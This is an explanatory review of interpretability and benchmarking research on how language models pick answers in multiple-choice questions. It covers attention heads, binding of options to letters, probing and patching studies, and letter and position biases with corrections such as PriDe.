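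Decision heads attend from the last position mainly to the line break at the end of each option. The hidden state at each line break contains a code for that option, which the head copies to the last position. The copied codes form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. When persuasion succeeds, the head's output moves from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's cluster. Sun and colleagues describe this as a sharp jump rather than a gradual loss of confidence. However, they kept only cases in which the chosen option led by at least ten percentage points before and after persuasion, which excludes the borderline cases where a gradual shift would be easiest to see.

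Restoring only these heads' attention patterns, without changing what they would copy from each position, gives about 70% to 90% of the full recovery (last column of the table). Persuasion therefore works mostly by moving the heads' attention to another option.

The researchers traced this attention to a single direction in the hidden states. They approximated the score that determines how much attention an option receives as a product of three numbers:

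score of option *j* ≈ (*u*_q · *r*_last) × *c* × (*u*_k · *r*_*j*)

Here *r*_last is the hidden state at the last position, *r*_*j* is the hidden state at the end of option *j*, *u*_q and *u*_k are two fixed directions, and *c* is a constant that comes from the head's weights. The first two factors are positive and the same for every option, so they affect only how strongly the head concentrates its attention. The option with the largest third factor receives the most attention.

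To test this, they removed the direction from all the keys and then added a large amount of it to the key of one chosen option. They repeated this for each of the four options, so if the change had no effect, the model would select the chosen option 25% of the time. Llama selected it in 56% of cases, Gemma in 76%, OLMo in 88% and Qwen in 90%. Random directions left the rate at about 25%. The direction clearly influences the choice, but Llama still selected a different option in almost half the cases.

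Persuasive passages influence this direction through earlier heads, which attend from the options' tokens to words in the passage, including the name of the promoted answer. When Sun and colleagues replaced that name with a phrase such as "a person", the models answered correctly. The researchers then copied the outputs of eight earlier heads from the edited prompts into the original persuasive ones, which recovered 26% to 63% of the difference in the correct option's probability.

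The decision heads also influence answers when the prompt contains no persuasion. In another test, a short prompt lacked the information needed to answer, so the correct option was "cannot be determined". A longer version supplied the missing evidence. Copying a single head's output from the longer prompt into the shorter one produced the answer that the evidence supported in 45% of cases for L17 H24 in Llama and 47% for L29 H11 in Gemma. Each had the largest effect of any head in its model. In Qwen, L24 H29 also ranked first but changed the answer in only 6% of cases, because the model started with a very strong preference for "cannot be determined".

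### An earlier step or a different circuit?

Sun and colleagues think that their decision heads correspond more closely to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads, which attend to the labels. The content gatherers attend to the end of the correct option's text and influence the later heads. If so, the two studies describe different steps of a similar process, and the apparent contradiction between them goes away.

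The persuasion study also suggests how a content gatherer comes to attend to nitrogen rather than oxygen in the atmosphere question, which Lieberum and colleagues left open. Their guess relied on the query, but in the four newer models the keys distinguish the options much more than the query does. The end of "nitrogen" would already have a higher value along the important direction before the decision head acts, much like the "correct answer" signal that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This doesn't explain how the model recognises nitrogen as correct, because Sun and colleagues traced how a persuasive passage changes this value, but not how factual knowledge produces it.

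The findings could still conflict on what happens next. If the code that a decision head copies from the end of an option already includes the letter, later heads that attend to the labels, like those in Chinchilla, are less necessary. Sun and colleagues did not trace the path from the decision heads to the final letter, so their results do not settle this. In Llama 3, two heads in the last two layers, L30 H27 and L31 H1, also recovered 12 and 11 points of the correct option's probability. They could be counterparts of the correct letter heads, depending on where they attend.

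There is some evidence that models other than Chinchilla have heads that attend to labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examines Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. For every head, the researchers measured the difference between the highest and second-highest attention to the four labels. Four heads ranked in the top ten for every set of labels they tried, and the paper calls these copy heads. This shows that the heads concentrate on one label at a time, but not that the model's answer depends on these heads.

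### What a head's role can mean

Names such as "decision head" suggest that a head performs the same single function in any prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how well this kind of description holds in three instruction-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. None of the tasks used lettered options, so the results apply to multiple choice only indirectly.

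Quirke looked for heads whose removal harmed one kind of task, then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the task from their activations. He also tested whether restoring a head's original activation repaired the damage. Finally, he moved the activation into a prompt that asked for a different operation, to see whether the model would perform the original operation instead.

No head in the study cleanly transferred an operation, though one in Qwen2.5 7B passed the earlier tests. Removing it damaged answers about clock times, and restoring its activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved its activation from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt instead. The head had therefore carried something general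 about the other prompt, and nothing showed that it had carried addition.

By this standard, the evidence on multiple choice varies in strength. Wiegreffe and colleagues moved activations between two orderings of the same question. Their result shows that the head at layer 24 carries information that distinguishes the two orderings, but this could be the option's letter, position or content. Sun and colleagues also stayed within one question when they restored a head's output from the control prompt. Their test of the direction in the keys is stronger evidence, because they found the direction on one set of questions and used it to change the answers on another, while random directions had no such effect. This supports the claim that these heads' attention guides the choice in many prompts, but not that the heads make the decision. Sun and colleagues describe the heads as copying.

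A more direct test would be to insert a decision head's output from a question whose answer is C into an unrelated question whose answer is B. If the head carries the option's identity, the model's answer should change to C. As a control, inserting an output from another question whose answer is B should change nothing. The joint patch of 45 components in Chinchilla came close to this test because it used a second prompt with a different correct letter.

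Quirke's results do not show that such a test would fail. He ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and an arithmetic operation may be harder to move than the identity of one option among four. He also warns that his method might miss a portable state, because he could confirm only in limited settings that it detects known ones.

### Common steps at different depths

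In every model where researchers have traced this part of the process, a few attention heads bring information about the chosen option to the last position, but the depth of these heads varies considerably. Chinchilla's most influential content gatherer is in layer 24 of 80, less than a third of the way through the network. The decision heads are just past the middle in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and around 60% to 67% of the way through in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The important head in the older Olmo is about three quarters of the way through. Parameter count does not explain this order, since three of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Researchers therefore have to search for the right layer again in each new model.

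The heads involved may not be specific to multiple choice. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) studies questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. In Llama 3 8B, head 24 of layer 17 attends to the answer in the passage. Llama's decision head has the same number, but weights differ between versions of the model, so the head may behave differently in each. If it is the same head, it probably retrieves many kinds of relevant text, much like the answer-selecting head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

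The models differ most in how they handle labels. Chinchilla has trouble when the labels are numbers, but Olmo does not. In Qwen2.5-VL, the attention of the copy heads varies with the set of labels, though the same four heads stand out each time.

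## When does the model choose an option, and when does it attach the letter?

Patching at the last position doesn't show whether a model had already picked out nitrogen while reading the options. It also doesn't show whether the information that reaches the last position is the letter B, the second place in the list or the word "nitrogen". To separate these possibilities, researchers have drawn on work about the more general problem of how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together.

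### Binding in ordinary text

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Meta's open-weight model LLaMA 30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked it which city one of the two lives in. The model can't have learned these pairs in training, so it has to connect Alice with France and Bob with Thailand as it processes the text.

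They found that the model marks both members of a pair with a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. The hidden state at "France" is roughly a vector for France plus a vector for tag 0, and the state at "Alice" is a vector for Alice plus its own version of tag 0. Bob and Thailand get tag 1. For a country *a* in pair number *k*:

hidden state ≈ *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

If this is right, swapping the two countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the two country tags, added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". The model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they also swapped the names' tags, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Tags also worked across tasks. With three pairs, tags from a task about favourite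 foods gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for random vectors.

Multiple choice was an exception. Feng and Steinhardt placed two labelled options, "Negative" and "Positive", before a film review and asked the model to classify the review. LLaMA 30B could not do this, so they used Tulu 13B, an instruction-tuned model. They ran one prompt in which C meant negative and A meant positive, and another with the letters swapped. They then copied hidden states from one prompt to the other. Copying those at the last token of each option word and at the whitespace after it was enough to switch almost all the answers.

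The tokens at those positions and the order of the options are the same in both prompts, so a general tag for "first pair" or "second pair" would also be the same, and copying it would change nothing. The model must therefore have stored the letter itself at the end of the option's text, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. They found it in one model on a task with two options, but it resembles the option codes that Sun and colleagues later found at line breaks.

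Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what the tags encode. In one of their examples, Llama 2 7B reads a list that puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and four more objects in other boxes, then has to complete "Box Z contains the". They found a direction in the hidden state of the box's name along which the value rises with the box's place in the list. They call this place the ordering ID. When they moved the state of Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". When they moved it two steps, the model answered "map".

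The steps were not exact. A third step gave "map" again, and a fourth skipped the next item. When Dai and colleagues put filler words before the list, the value along the direction barely correlated with the number of added tokens, so it represents order in the list rather than position in the text. They examined only the box's name in the final query, which leaves open how the model numbers the items while reading them.

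Order seems to work best as an index for short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items, position alone explained the output well at the beginning and end but only about 20% of it in the middle. In the middle, the models also relied on the words themselves, for example by using "pie" to find the person who loves pie. Earlier studies had found that position was sufficient for lists of two or three pairs, and a question with four options is closer to those. Tests with ten or more options may depend less on position.

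### From a place in the list to a letter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer lettered questions through such an index, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods. Their hypothesis has two variables, X_Order, which is the position of the right option from 1 to 4, and O_Answer, which is the label at that position. In the atmosphere question, X_Order is 2 and O_Answer is B. The hypothesis covers how the model gets from the position to the letter, but not how it works out the position.

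With ordinary labels, the second option is always B, so the researchers used pairs of prompts with different labels to separate position from letter. Suppose a second prompt labels the gases Q, Z, R and X and lists nitrogen third. The researchers copy part of a hidden state from this prompt into the original one. If the copied part contains the correct option's position, the model should answer C, the label of the third item in the original list, although C is not the right answer in either prompt. If it contains the letter, the model should answer R. The score is the share of cases in which the output matches the prediction.

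Copying a whole hidden state can transfer both variables at once. Mueller and colleagues therefore also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of directions to replace so that the model produces the predicted output. They allowed it 16 directions for the place and tested it on a version of the Colors task and on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. The table gives the average score over all layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

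| Task and model | Place, by DAS | Place, by copying the whole state | Letter, by DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 44 (77) | 95 (97) |
| Colors, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 46 (68) | 94 (100) |
| Colors, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 49 (99) | 86 (95) |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 43 (74) | 88 (94) |
| ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 47 (72) | 88 (99) |

An intervention that does nothing would score well above zero for place. The scores average over prompt pairs that differ in the place, in the letters, or in both. When only the letters differ, the predicted answer is the original one, so an intervention that does nothing counts as a success. If the three kinds of pair have equal weight, this baseline is about 33%. The averages of 43% to 49% for the whole state are modestly above it, and the DAS scores are far above it.

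The most direct evidence comes from Qwen. Copying the whole state at its best layer, without using any learned directions, produced the answer predicted by place in 99% of cases. The state at that layer must therefore have carried the option's place but not yet a letter that could determine the output. This fits the suggestion by Wiegreffe and colleagues that Olmo finds the right option's place before it retrieves an unfamiliar label.

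In Gemma, distributed alignment search (DAS) could isolate the right option's place in the list in the middle layers, at that option's label and then at the last token. The state at the label cannot yet show that the option is right, so it probably supplies only the option's place in the list, which the model uses if that option turns out to be the answer.

DAS is trained using the hypothesis, so it is better at showing that a model has directions that behave like X_Order than that the model has no other way of producing the letter. The directions it finds are also linear, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this part of the benchmark from methods with non-linear components. Linear directions may therefore miss some of the information, although a more flexible method can also fit patterns that the model doesn't normally use.

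### A mark of correctness after each option

The experiments in *MIB* do not show when the information that the second option is right first appears in the model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for it at earlier points in the prompt. They tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions about the colours of objects. In the colour questions, they replaced each object's name with "this object", because a model might otherwise answer from the object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. Each prompt gives the question, then four options on separate lines, and ends with "Answer: (".

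They first trained a probe to predict whether each option is correct from the hidden state at the line break after it. They used 90% of the ARC-Easy questions for training and tested the probe on the rest, taking the option with the highest score as the answer to each question. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and stayed high to the end of the network.

Without further training, the same probe picked the right option in every colour question in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and layers 20 to 35 of Qwen. However, the right colour also appears in the question, so a probe that partly detects repeated words would do well on this test. The ARC-Easy results are therefore better evidence that the hidden states reflect whether an option answers the question.

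When the model processes the line break after "oxygen", it has not yet read "nitrogen", so any mark of correctness there can reflect only how well oxygen fits the question. Later marks can also reflect a comparison with the options already read. Wong and colleagues found some evidence that models record whether an option is correct. In the colour task, the hidden states at a label formed separate groups depending on whether the previous option was correct. Lieberum and colleagues had suggested that a label might contain this kind of information.

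Models may not always evaluate options in advance. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways models select items from a list. A few attention heads can encode the selection criterion in their queries and apply it to the items when the model needs the answer. Alternatively, the model can check each item while reading the list and store the result at that item as a flag. The signal that Wong and colleagues found at the line breaks looks like such a flag.

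### Shuffling the labels

Wong and colleagues then trained a second kind of probe to predict which of the four options is correct, and applied it at the line breaks after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (". At the line breaks, the probe reached high accuracy in the middle layers, before the model had read the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply.

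This still doesn't show what the probe detects, because "second option" and "option B" are the same thing in an ordinary list. The researchers separated them by shuffling the labels. For the atmosphere question, the test would work like this:

1. Train the probe on prompts with labels in the usual order, so that its answer "B" could mean either the second place or the letter B.
2. Keep the gases in the same order but change their labels to (C) oxygen, (A) nitrogen, (D) argon and (B) carbon dioxide. The right option is still second, but its letter is now A.
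3. Apply the old probe to the new hidden states without retraining it. If it answers "B", it is following the place. If it answers "A", it is following the letter.
4. Repeat this for many questions at every layer and token of interest.

After the last option, the probe's accuracy on the new letters collapsed in every layer, while its accuracy on the option's place in the list stayed high in the middle layers. Near the output, its accuracy on the place collapsed, and its accuracy on the letters was close to its maximum in late layers. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model selects an option by its content shortly after reading the list, then connects that option to the right label while processing "Answer: (".

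The paper is inconsistent about whether the probes predict the correct answer or the model's own choice. Its introduction describes the target as the symbol the model outputs, and the section on the line-break probe refers to the option the model will select. But the formal definition of the line-break probe and the description of the four-way probe both use the correct option as the label, so the researchers most likely trained both probes on the answer key.

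The difference matters when the model is wrong. If the model answers "oxygen" and the key is "nitrogen", a probe trained on the key gets credit for "nitrogen". The paper does not mention restricting the data to questions that the models answered correctly, and it gives no separate results for wrong answers. Its probes therefore show when the correct option becomes decodable. They are evidence of when the model chooses an option only to the extent that the model is right. A strong model's answers differ from the key on few ARC-Easy questions; Mueller and colleagues measured 93% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. Other work focuses on the questions where the two differ, because a probe may be right there when the model is wrong.

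### Does the decoded signal control the answer?

To find out whether these signals affect the output, Wong and colleagues patched them from one prompt into another. Suppose the right answer is B in a "clean" prompt and D in an altered one. They run the altered prompt with part of a hidden state from the clean prompt and measure how far the logit of B recovers:

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_altered) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_altered)

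Each ℓ is the logit of B in one of the runs. If it is 10 in the clean run, 4 in the altered run and 8.5 after patching, faithfulness is (8.5 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the logit to its clean value. The value exceeds 1 if the patch raises the logit above its clean value, and is negative if the patch lowers it. Because the formula uses only the logit of B, it does not show how often the final answer changed.

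For the signal at the line breaks, they replaced only the component along the probe's direction *w*, a vector of length 1:

*r*_patched = *r*_altered + (*w* · *r*_clean − *w* · *r*_altered) *w*

They altered the prompts in two ways. In one, nitrogen stays second but swaps labels with carbon dioxide, so nitrogen is D and carbon dioxide is B. In the other, the labels stay in order and the two gases swap places. They also matched the lines of the two prompts in two ways, either by content, which copies the state from the nitrogen line to the nitrogen line, or by label, which copies it from line B to line B. In each case they patched both swapped options.

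| Model and change to the prompt | By content, probe direction | By content, whole state | By label, probe direction | By label, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labels exchanged | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama, contents exchanged | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, labels exchanged | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, contents exchanged | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

When the researchers matched lines by label, changing a single direction moved the output far towards B, especially in Llama. In the altered prompt, carbon dioxide is on line B. The patch gives that line nitrogen's correctness score and gives nitrogen carbon dioxide's low score. The marks at the line breaks therefore influence the answer.

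Wong and colleagues take the much weaker effect of matching by content as a sign that this signal is tied to the label. A simpler explanation is that the signal only marks whether an option is correct. Nitrogen is correct in both prompts, so its correctness score should be about the same in both, and copying it from one to the other should change little. This would explain the values near zero, but not the −0.28 in Llama.

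The results for whole states suggest that a model may attach the letter earlier than the two-stage account implies. When only the labels change, nitrogen is second in both prompts, and the two states at its line break differ mainly in the letter. Copying these states between lines with the same content gave a faithfulness of 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. So the state at the line break after "nitrogen" seems to contain the letter B already, as in Feng and Steinhardt's direct binding, and the output largely follows it. If so, the late stage may retrieve a letter that the model attached while reading the option. The four-way probe would not detect this, because it tests for the winner's letter after the whole list, not for each option's letter on its own line.

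Llama's low value for the whole state in the table is hard to explain. When the contents swapped places, matching by label gave 0.75 for the single direction but only 0.18 for the whole state. Wong and colleagues suggest that a whole state from another prompt conflicts with the text around it. In Qwen, the value for the whole state is 0.91, so the problem does not appear there.

They also patched the four-way probe's signal by replacing the hidden state's components along all the directions the probe uses. The patch had a negligible effect after the last option, where the probe identifies the winner well, and did no better at the word "Answer". Faithfulness rose sharply only at the final bracket, where it exceeded 1.

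When only the labels change, this patch could not have worked after the last option, because nitrogen remains second and the code for the winner's place is the same in both prompts. When the contents swap places, the code should change from second to fourth, but the effect was still negligible. So the winner's place can be decoded after the last option, but changing it along the probe's directions barely affects the letter the model gives.

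The rest of the network may not use that signal. The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found attend to the line break at the end of each option, so they could compare the separate marks there without a summary after the list. A patch at one position also leaves the marks on the other lines unchanged, and these could outweigh it. Alternatively, later layers may use the winner's place but read it from directions that the probe missed. Replacing the whole hidden state after the last option would test this explanation, and patching all the line breaks together would show how much the separate marks contribute.

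Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the model has the information needed to identify the right option by the end of the list. They go further and describe the model as committing early to a winner, although they accept that the signal after the last option does not control the answer by itself. The model may not have chosen an option by then, so later layers may do more than translate a choice into a letter.

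It is also unknown how often a model picks the right option internally and then gives the wrong letter. Mueller and colleagues discarded every question a model got wrong, and Wong and colleagues did not analyse wrong answers separately.

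## How much do the letters and the order of the options change the score?

A model that has identified the right option can still give the wrong letter if it has a strong bias towards another letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by moving every right answer in MMLU to A, then to B, and so on. One model's accuracy varied by 31 points, even though the questions and the wording of the options stayed the same.

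| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo leads LLaMA 30B by 14 points when the options are in their original order, but trails it by 3 points when all the right answers are at A.

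Zheng and colleagues compare models using RStd, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on four groups of questions: those whose right answer is A, B, C or D. RStd is zero if the model is equally accurate whichever letter is correct. Across 20 models on MMLU, it ranged from 4.1 to 28.7 percentage points.

### Label or position?

A model that chooses B too often may be biased towards the letter B or towards the second option in the list. Zheng and colleagues used two tests to separate these biases. In the first, they shuffled the letters so that B could label an option anywhere in the list. A preference for the second position then no longer favours any one letter, so the remaining imbalance between letters comes from the letters themselves. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which leaves only the effect of position.

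For GPT-3.5 Turbo, RStd on MMLU was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Removing the letters lowered RStd by an average of 6.4 points across the 20 models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias is the main cause, and that position bias varies irregularly between models and tasks. But in Llama 2 13B, RStd rose from 7.5 to 9.6 when the letters were removed, perhaps because the two biases had partly cancelled each other out.

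For the open-weight models, removing the letters also meant scoring the text of the options, so part of the reduction may come from the new scoring method. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on other models and considered it inconclusive because the change in RStd varied so much. When they replaced A, B, C and D with rarer symbols, accuracy fell in every model and RStd rose in most. The fall in accuracy fits the late switch to unusual labels in Olmo and Qwen. Familiar letters are therefore not the only source of bias, but it remains uncertain how much bias comes from the labels and how much from the position of the options.

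### Correcting the bias with PriDe

Zheng and colleagues' correction method, PriDe, does not need to separate the two biases. It treats the probability of a letter as the product of a prior, which belongs to the letter and its usual place, and a belief about the option that the letter labels:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

The method works as follows:

1. Take a small random sample of the test questions, such as 5%.
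2. Ask each of them four times, rotating the options so that every option appears once at every letter.
3. For each letter, average the logarithms of its four probabilities. Each letter has labelled every option once, so the beliefs contribute the same amount to all four averages. Any differences come from the prior, which softmax recovers from the averages.
4. Average the priors over the sample.
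5. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

In the atmosphere question, oxygen is A and nitrogen is B. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and its prior for those letters is 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%. The method, which never uses the answer key, divides each probability by the prior for its letter. This gives 1.07, 1.60, 0.60 and 0.30, so the answer changes from oxygen to nitrogen.

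With a 5% sample, PriDe takes 15% more compute than a single run. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered RStd by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3. Rotating the options in every question and averaging each option's probabilities lowered RStd by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took four times as much compute as a single run. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

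The method assumes that the order of the options does not affect the model's belief about each one, and that the same prior applies to every question. The second assumption held fairly well across subjects, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the sample came from a very different subject.

### Order matters most when the model is unsure

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the answer key to choose the best and worst option order for each question. GPT-4 scored 57% on abstract algebra with the original order, 27% with the worst orders and 80% with the best. On a logic task, it scored 92.3% with the original order and ranged from 84.2% to 97.3%. The older InstructGPT ranged from 24.6% to 98.7% on the same task.

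The researchers picked the order after seeing how the model answered, so no ordinary test would produce scores this extreme. In effect, the lower score is the share of questions the model gets right in every order tried, and the upper score is the share it gets right in at least one.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that answers change when a model is unsure between its top two or three options and the order then favours one of them. In support, they found that the range of scores across orders was wider where models made more errors, and that InstructGPT also changed its answer on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 did. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions whose answers had changed. The 94% figure is weaker evidence without a comparable figure for questions whose answers did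 not change.

A majority vote over ten random orders of the options raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 points, depending on the task, and GPT-4's by 0 to 2 points.

### Changes in leaderboard rank

Small changes to how options are labeled, ordered, or scored can change how models rank, because they affect some models' scores more than others. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 models on MMLU and found that such changes could move a model by up to eight places. The changes included using rare symbols as labels, putting every right answer at B, and scoring the text of options shown one at a time.

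A test of order alone covered three subjects, whose questions were checked by hand because options such as "all of the above" make no sense in some positions. Five of the 11 models changed rank after the options were shuffled. Yi 6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth, while Llama 2 13B Chat gained 6.0 and rose from ninth to fifth. Yi 34B and Llama 2 70B stayed first and second. The three subjects have about 300 questions in total, so some closely matched models could have changed places by chance.

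Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that Yi 6B may have overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but they could not check this without the model's training data.

### One bias score, two causes

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) show that one bias score is the product of how often a model's answers change with the order of the options and how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the letters. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in both.

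They ask every question once in each rotation of its options, so each option appears once at each letter. They call a question stable if the model chooses the same option every time, right or wrong, and say it flips otherwise. One example question is what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3 Mini answers A in all four rotations, so it chooses a different option each time, and the question flips.

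Let *F* be the share of questions that flip, *g*(*r*) the share of those questions' answers that fall on letter *r*, and *f*(*r*) the same share for all questions. A stable question contributes one answer to every letter, because its chosen option visits each letter once. Stable questions therefore spread their answers evenly, and:

*f*(*r*) = (1 − *F*) × 1/*K* + *F* × *g*(*r*)

Subtracting 1/*K* from both sides gives:

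*f*(*r*) − 1/*K* = *F* × (*g*(*r*) − 1/*K*)

Every letter's deviation from an even share is thus *F* times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation over the letters scales in the same way:

SD(*f*) = *F* × SD(*g*)

The left side is the pooled bias score, *F* is the flip rate and SD(*g*) is the positional skew. All three can be computed without an answer key. The identity holds exactly for any set of orders in which every option appears equally often at every letter.

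Here is an invented example with 100 four-option questions, which give 400 answers per model:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 40 | 10 |
| Their answers on A, B, C, D | 48, 40, 40, 32 | 18, 10, 10, 2 |
| Stable questions' answers on each letter | 60 | 90 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 108, 100, 100, 92 | 108, 100, 100, 92 |
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Positional skew | 0.035 | 0.141 |
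| Pooled bias score | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The two models have the same totals and the same bias score, but Model X changes its answer on four times as many questions as Model Y and leans only slightly towards A. Model Y rarely changes its answer, but when it does, it chooses A nine times as often as D.

If each question is asked once with its right answer at each letter, RStd equals the flip rate multiplied by how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies across the letters.

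High accuracy also limits the flip rate, because the model gets every question that flips wrong in at least one rotation. With *K* rotations, the flip rate can't exceed *K* times the average error rate, so a model that averages 96% over four rotations can flip on at most 16% of the questions. Accuracy in any two rotations can differ by no more than the flip rate.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on up to 12 benchmarks each. More accurate models flipped much less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). The limit just described does not fully explain this. Flips were also more common when the model's top two options had similar probabilities, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation predicts. The positional skew mostly followed the letters that the model's prior favoured.

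### What the common fixes change

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the reversal product, which involves running the model on each question with the options in a given order and in the reverse order, then multiplying each option's two probabilities. The results below are averages over benchmarks with at least three options. The placement range is the difference in accuracy between putting the right answers at the best letter and putting them at the worst.

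| Method | Placement range (points) | Model pairs whose ranking changes with the order | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions stably wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product reduce the placement range by similar amounts. PriDe mainly reduces the skew and barely changes the flip rate, while the reversal product mainly reduces the flip rate and also leaves fewer changes in ranking.

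Reducing flips does not always increase the number of correct answers. When the model's answers stop flipping with the reversal product, they are wrong on about two in five of those questions. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen the same wrong option more often than any other.

The reversal product also cancels only some kinds of letter bias. Reversing the list swaps the option at A with the one at D, and the option at B with the one at C. A steady preference for earlier letters therefore cancels out, because every option appears once early and once late. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, because the first and last options are at A or D both times.

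### Newer models

In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment of moving the right answers, using questions from Chilean teacher exams. Some of the models did worse when the right answer was D, though the experiment could not show whether the letter or the last position was the cause. The exam's right answers were spread almost evenly over the letters, so the ordinary test scores were still very close to the average over all four placements. A benchmark with evenly spread answers can therefore give a fair average score even when a model has this kind of bias.

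Ok and colleagues also tested three recent closed models on 535 MMLU questions. These models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the team asked the questions twice with the options in the same order to measure how often the answers changed.

| Model | Answers that differ when the order is the same | Answers that differ when the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
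| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering had a clear additional effect only in GPT-6 Luna. None of the three models showed a significant preference for particular positions, although the test was conservative. In these models, much of what looks like sensitivity to order is ordinary variation between runs. The results come from five MMLU subjects and may not carry over to harder tests, where models are less sure of their answers.

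### Components that favour a letter

Models in the GPT-2 family have a strong bias towards the letter A. To find its source, Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, used vocabulary projection on questions that the models got wrong. They found attention heads and parts of MLPs that raise the logit of A. Changing these components reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

GPT-2 may be a poor guide to larger models. The version that Robinson and colleagues tested could hardly bind options to letters, so little except a letter bias could determine its answers. But larger models also have components that could create a similar bias, such as Chinchilla's single-letter heads and the heads in Olmo that make only particular letters more likely.

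Later methods also intervene inside the network. Ok and colleagues describe one that removes nodes linked to the bias and another that alters attention heads and MLP vectors. If removing or altering these components reduces the bias, they contributed to it, but they may only pass on a preference that arose earlier in the network. Ok and colleagues analysed only the models' outputs, so their own results do not show where the preference arose.

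### When the first letter differs from the written answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the letter that instruction-tuned models scored highest as the next token with the answer they went on to write. In the worst setting, the two differed in more than 60% of cases. The mismatch was especially common in models with extensive training on conversation or safety, partly because they often began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. Telling the models to begin with a letter did not remove the mismatch.

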